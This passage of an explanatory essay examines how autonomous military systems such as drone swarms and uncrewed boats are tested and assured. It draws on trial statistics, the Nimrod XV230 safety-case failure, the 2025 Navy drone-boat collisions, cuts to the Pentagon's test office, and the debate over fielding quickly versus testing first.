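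Software changes cause a different problem, because strictly speaking the old trials were trials of another system. If an army runs 500 clean trials a month and retrains its classifier every month, no version ever has a bound below 0.6%, even after ten years. Engineers will object that much of the old evidence still applies. If a fraction $f$ of it survives each update, the army's effective number of trials levels off at

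$$n = \frac{500}{1-f}$$

When half the evidence carries over at each update, the total is 1,000 trials and the bound is 0.3%. Reaching 30,000 trials would require more than 98% to carry over every time. That would be hard to defend for a neural network, since retraining it on images of snow can change how it classifies a truck in sunshine.

Updates are also likely to come faster as AI writes more of the code. Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026 treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and require a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Developers must also record which models and versions they used. These records help testers decide which trials to repeat after a software change, as Directive 3000.09 already expects, but testers still have to run those trials.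 Run-time assurance reduces this testing for the limits that an unchanged monitor can enforce.

### How a safety case can look complete

Trials alone can't show that a system is safe, so engineers combine them with hazard analyses, proofs and service records in a safety case. The best-known military example of a safety case going wrong involves a crewed aircraft. On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review*, and Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary.

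Fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot duct. Engineers had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The danger came from the combination, as it did with the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado.

A safety case should have caught it. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, the Ministry of Defence's project team did the third, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard, H73, yet gave the impression at handover that it had finished. The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The three organisations relied on one another, much as the drones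 did at the farmhouse, so their agreement was little better evidence that the aircraft was safe than one organisation's opinion.

Many of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weak evidence of safety, because the aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment for much of that time and the RAF had since begun to fly it harder as it aged. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which had caused no alarm, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers.

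He was just as critical of military safety cases in general. He said they were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and were written to argue that equipment was safe rather than to find out why it might not be. Outside consultants wrote many of them. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that the aircraft had a safety case.

Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them. He wanted the ministry to write shorter documents itself, with help from the people who fly and maintain the equipment, and to rename them "risk cases". The review's findings support his view. H73 was on the list, and the review concluded that competent work would have prevented the accident, so the fault lay with people who did not do or read the work.

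The defence is weaker for emergent behaviour because the hazard may not be on the list, and a reviewer cannot easily tell what is missing. A partial remedy is to state in advance what would prove the argument wrong. If the case assumes that no more than three drones will gather over one object, a fourth joining them on any mission should ground the swarm until engineers find out why.

### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

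In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled one from the side and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported the following month. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

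Weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This explanation is provisional because the source was anonymous and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. It would fit Maier's warning that the greatest dangers in a system of systems lie at the interfaces. A company that tested its boat alone in open water would not have learned how it behaved near a rival's stopped boat.

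After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. The Navy office that bought the boats was also under review after a series of setbacks. The Navy had already dismissed the office's admiral after the Navy inspector general upheld a complaint.

In one sense the tests worked, since they exposed faults before anyone used the boats in combat. But two accidents don't give a failure rate without the number of hours the boats ran. It is unclear whether similar accidents happened in 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that three of Saronic's Corsair boats struck a naval base at Bandar Abbas in Iran in July 2026, the first time US forces had used sea drones in combat. Even if only three boats set out, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a failure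 rate as high as 63%.

### Who does the testing

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) in 1983 to independently assess whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30 and ended its contractor support. He said the office's redundant functions slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

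A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise, and had lost access to test data for about two months. There were gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals and matters a great deal for drones. According to a critical letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August, the testing office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 and included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster route to service.

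Some of the removals had ordinary causes, such as cancelled programmes or completed tests. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* also notes that the audit found a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. But a smaller test office is less likely to confirm such a case, so the absence of one is weak reassurance. Outsiders can also see less of the office's work now, because by the end of July 2026 it had removed all its public annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its duties, and Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argue in the letter that the Pentagon is not complying.

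The Pentagon is building a larger organisation to field autonomous systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered a single manager for uncrewed systems in July 2026. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent also obtained a memo of 30 November that set the timetable (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

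| Deadline | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and to keep adapting them. The memo's wording does not mention testing, so it will matter a great deal whether the command gives independent testers a say before it fields an update.

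Britain's Ministry of Defence has had rules for dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, since November 2024. They make named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry and require teams to consider ethical risks throughout a system's life. The rules operate alongside the safety case system that Haddon-Cave criticised. Under ministry guidance, teams begin a safety case at the concept stage and keep developing it into service. This is at least the right order, whereas the Nimrod's engineers had to reconstruct their safety case some 30 years late.

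### Fielding fast or testing first

Hegseth bases his case for speed on Ukraine, which he thinks shows "the need for a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) similarly argues that the Navy should routinely experiment with prototypes in real operations. The statistics give this view some support. If the enemy changes tactics every few months, three years of trials will produce excellent evidence about tactics it no longer uses. No test range reproduces a real opponent, and soldiers may die while they wait for a weapon that would have protected them.

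Learning from mistakes in use requires somebody to notice them. A drone that explodes against the wrong truck behind enemy lines destroys its own camera, and its unit may record a success. Developers are least likely to learn of errors that kill civilians, because the victims have no way to report to them. Large orders make an unnoticed flaw more dangerous, since every copy shares it. In September 2026 the US Navy ordered 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels at about $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*), only months after seven companies had begun testing uncrewed craft at sea.

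The two sides disagree less if testers join a project at the start. In December 2025 GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers in planning how to buy a weapon and to test the weapon repeatedly during development. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five, but by August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the letter from Warren and Norcross.

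An army can also gather evidence quickly without handing over decisions quickly. It could send the search drones out early but require a person to approve every weapon release, while the software records what it would have done alone. Each recorded decision then counts towards the 30,000 without putting anyone at extra risk, provided somebody later finds out what was on the ground. This works only where the radio link holds, and it doesn't show what the swarm would do after firing, such as moving on to a neighbouring drone's target. Testers would have to study that with live releases on a range, using staged traffic and colleagues paid to deceive the drones.
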